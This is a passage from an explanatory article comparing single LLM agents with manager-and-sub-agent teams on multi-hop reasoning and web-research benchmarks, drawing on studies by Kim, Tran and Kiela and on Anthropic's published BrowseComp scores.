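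The equation also wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three of these models, at 56%. The hybrid never got more than 44%. Even these models are about a year old. GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 might well score above 45% as a single agent on this benchmark, and the experiment provides no direct evidence about what a manager would add to them.

Kim and colleagues also paired a strong model with a weak one from the same company. Teams with the strong model as sub-agents scored 2 to 5 points higher than teams with the strong model as manager. Cai and colleagues found that the manager's model mattered more, but their sub-agents had to look up only one fact at a time. With OpenAI's and Google's models, teams with the weak model in either role scored 13 to 19 points lower than teams with the strong model in both.

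### Tran and Kiela's information argument

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning Under Equal Thinking*, make a theoretical case for the single agent. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that agents in a team write from that context. The messages can't reveal more about the answer than the text they came from:

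*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

*I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one thing from another. The formula is the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. The best possible decision based on *C* is therefore at least as accurate as the best possible one based on *M*. The single agent could use any method that works with the messages by writing the same messages to itself and then applying the method.

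The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context and that the messages come only from information already in that context.

Web search breaks the second assumption. If 13 sub-agents read the board pages of 65 companies, their findings contain facts from pages that a single agent would have to open itself. If the single agent did open them all, the inequality would apply again, but its context would be so long that the first assumption would fail. In a related result, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that messages between agents can't add information about the answer if all the agents have the same evidence. Messages can add information only if the agents start with different evidence and pass it on correctly.

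### Equal thinking without web search

Tran and Kiela tested the argument with four models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. The questions came from two sets, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and require several linked facts, like the chained question. The agents had to answer by reasoning, without tools. Every arrangement had the same limit on thinking tokens, which exclude the prompts and final answers.

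The table shows average accuracy across the models and question sets for four of the arrangements. In the step-by-step team, a planner divides the question and each agent passes its result to the next. The team with parallel sub-tasks is closest to a manager with several sub-agents.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Step-by-step team | Parallel sub-tasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
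| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens the teams led, but no arrangement produced useful reasoning, so their lead means little. At 1,000 the single agent beat all three teams. At 10,000 it matched the debate team and still beat the two teams that divided the question.

Comparing two systems question by question can give a more precise estimate of the difference between their scores. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 MuSiQue questions with a limit of 1,000 tokens. Only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the step-by-step team was right on 72, so the single agent led by 4.4 points. The standard error of that lead is 1.9 points if we treat the two scores as unrelated, but 1.2 if we count only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. The lead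 is therefore very unlikely to be chance.

In the same test, both arrangements had the same token limit, but the single agent's visible reasoning averaged about 260 tokens and the team's about 530. The single agent won with roughly half the visible reasoning, which strengthens the case against the team. Tran and Kiela caution that Gemini's count of thinking tokens is only approximate.

For research agents, though, the lack of a search tool is a major limitation. Both systems were wrong on 714 of the 1,175 questions, and on those the correct answer appeared in either system's reasoning only about 3% of the time. The models probably didn't know the necessary facts, which a search might have supplied but dividing up the thinking could not. The experiment is good evidence about the drawbacks of passing messages, but it can't measure the benefit of reading more pages.

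Tran and Kiela also compared the single agent with the step-by-step team after damaging the text given to Qwen3. When they replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, the team did clearly better. When they only added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is more like what a web search brings in, the single agent stayed ahead, though by less than with clean text. A team therefore seems to have an advantage only when the context is quite badly damaged.

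### Paired scores from Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has published BrowseComp scores for a single agent and for a manager with sub-agents, using the same model for both. The table gives the corrected March 2026 scores from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Best single agent | Manager and sub-agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.0% | 82.1% | 8.1 points |
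| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% | 2.8 points |

With 1,266 questions, Sonnet's gain is about five standard errors and Opus's about two, if we treat the scores as independent. The single-agent figure is the best of several configurations, which slightly favors the single agent. Benchmark leakage may favor the team, which makes more searches and so has more chances to find a leaked answer.

Sonnet, the weaker model, gained more from delegation than Opus did, even after accounting for Opus having less room to improve. Sub-agents removed about 31% of Sonnet's errors and 17% of Opus's. A single Opus agent still scored higher than Sonnet with sub-agents, so on this benchmark a developer using a single Sonnet agent would have gained slightly more by switching to Opus than by adding sub-agents.

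Both single agents scored far above 45%, yet both teams scored higher, so the threshold doesn't seem to carry over to long searches on the live web. But the different token limits may explain some or all of Opus's 2.8-point gain.

### Why the results differ

Whether a manager helps depends more on the kind of question than on its difficulty. Kim and colleagues gave financial analysis and Minecraft planning almost the same complexity score, 0.407 and 0.419 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a manager greatly improved results on the financial analysis and greatly worsened them on the planning. The financial questions split into parts that different agents could research at the same time, while each step of the planning depended on the one before. BrowseComp questions are in between. Several agents can check different clues at once, but a useful search often depends on a candidate that an earlier search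 found.

Context limits explain much of the difference between the controlled studies and Anthropic's scores. At 3,000 tokens a step, ten steps would add only 30,000 tokens, so Kim and colleagues' single agent would seldom have nearly filled its window. Tran and Kiela's agents had at most 10,000 thinking tokens and no web pages to read. In both studies, the teams had the overhead of passing messages but little chance to benefit from separate contexts. Anthropic's BrowseComp runs with Opus 4.6 were long enough to need compaction, so separate contexts could help there.

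The budget affects how to read both the gains and the failures. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues' manager could take more steps than the single agent and still did no better on average, which is strong evidence against a benefit in that setup. Their 80.8% gain on financial analysis is harder to judge. If the budget is measured in average reasoning tokens, which they report as equal, the result counts as a gain. If it is measured in steps, the result is undetermined, because the single agent had a much lower limit and might have read more filings with more steps.

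A team usually adds less when the model is stronger, as with Sonnet and Opus, but not always. Tran and Kiela ran several generations of Gemini on MuSiQue with no limit on thinking. From Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, the single agent and the step-by-step team both improved with each stronger model, and the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. The team had no advantage with the weaker models, so there was none for a stronger model to reduce.

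None of these tests included table-filling tasks like those in WideSearch. Those tasks should suit parallel sub-agents best, but the published gains from sub-agents on them come from comparisons where the single agent searched far less or had no context management.
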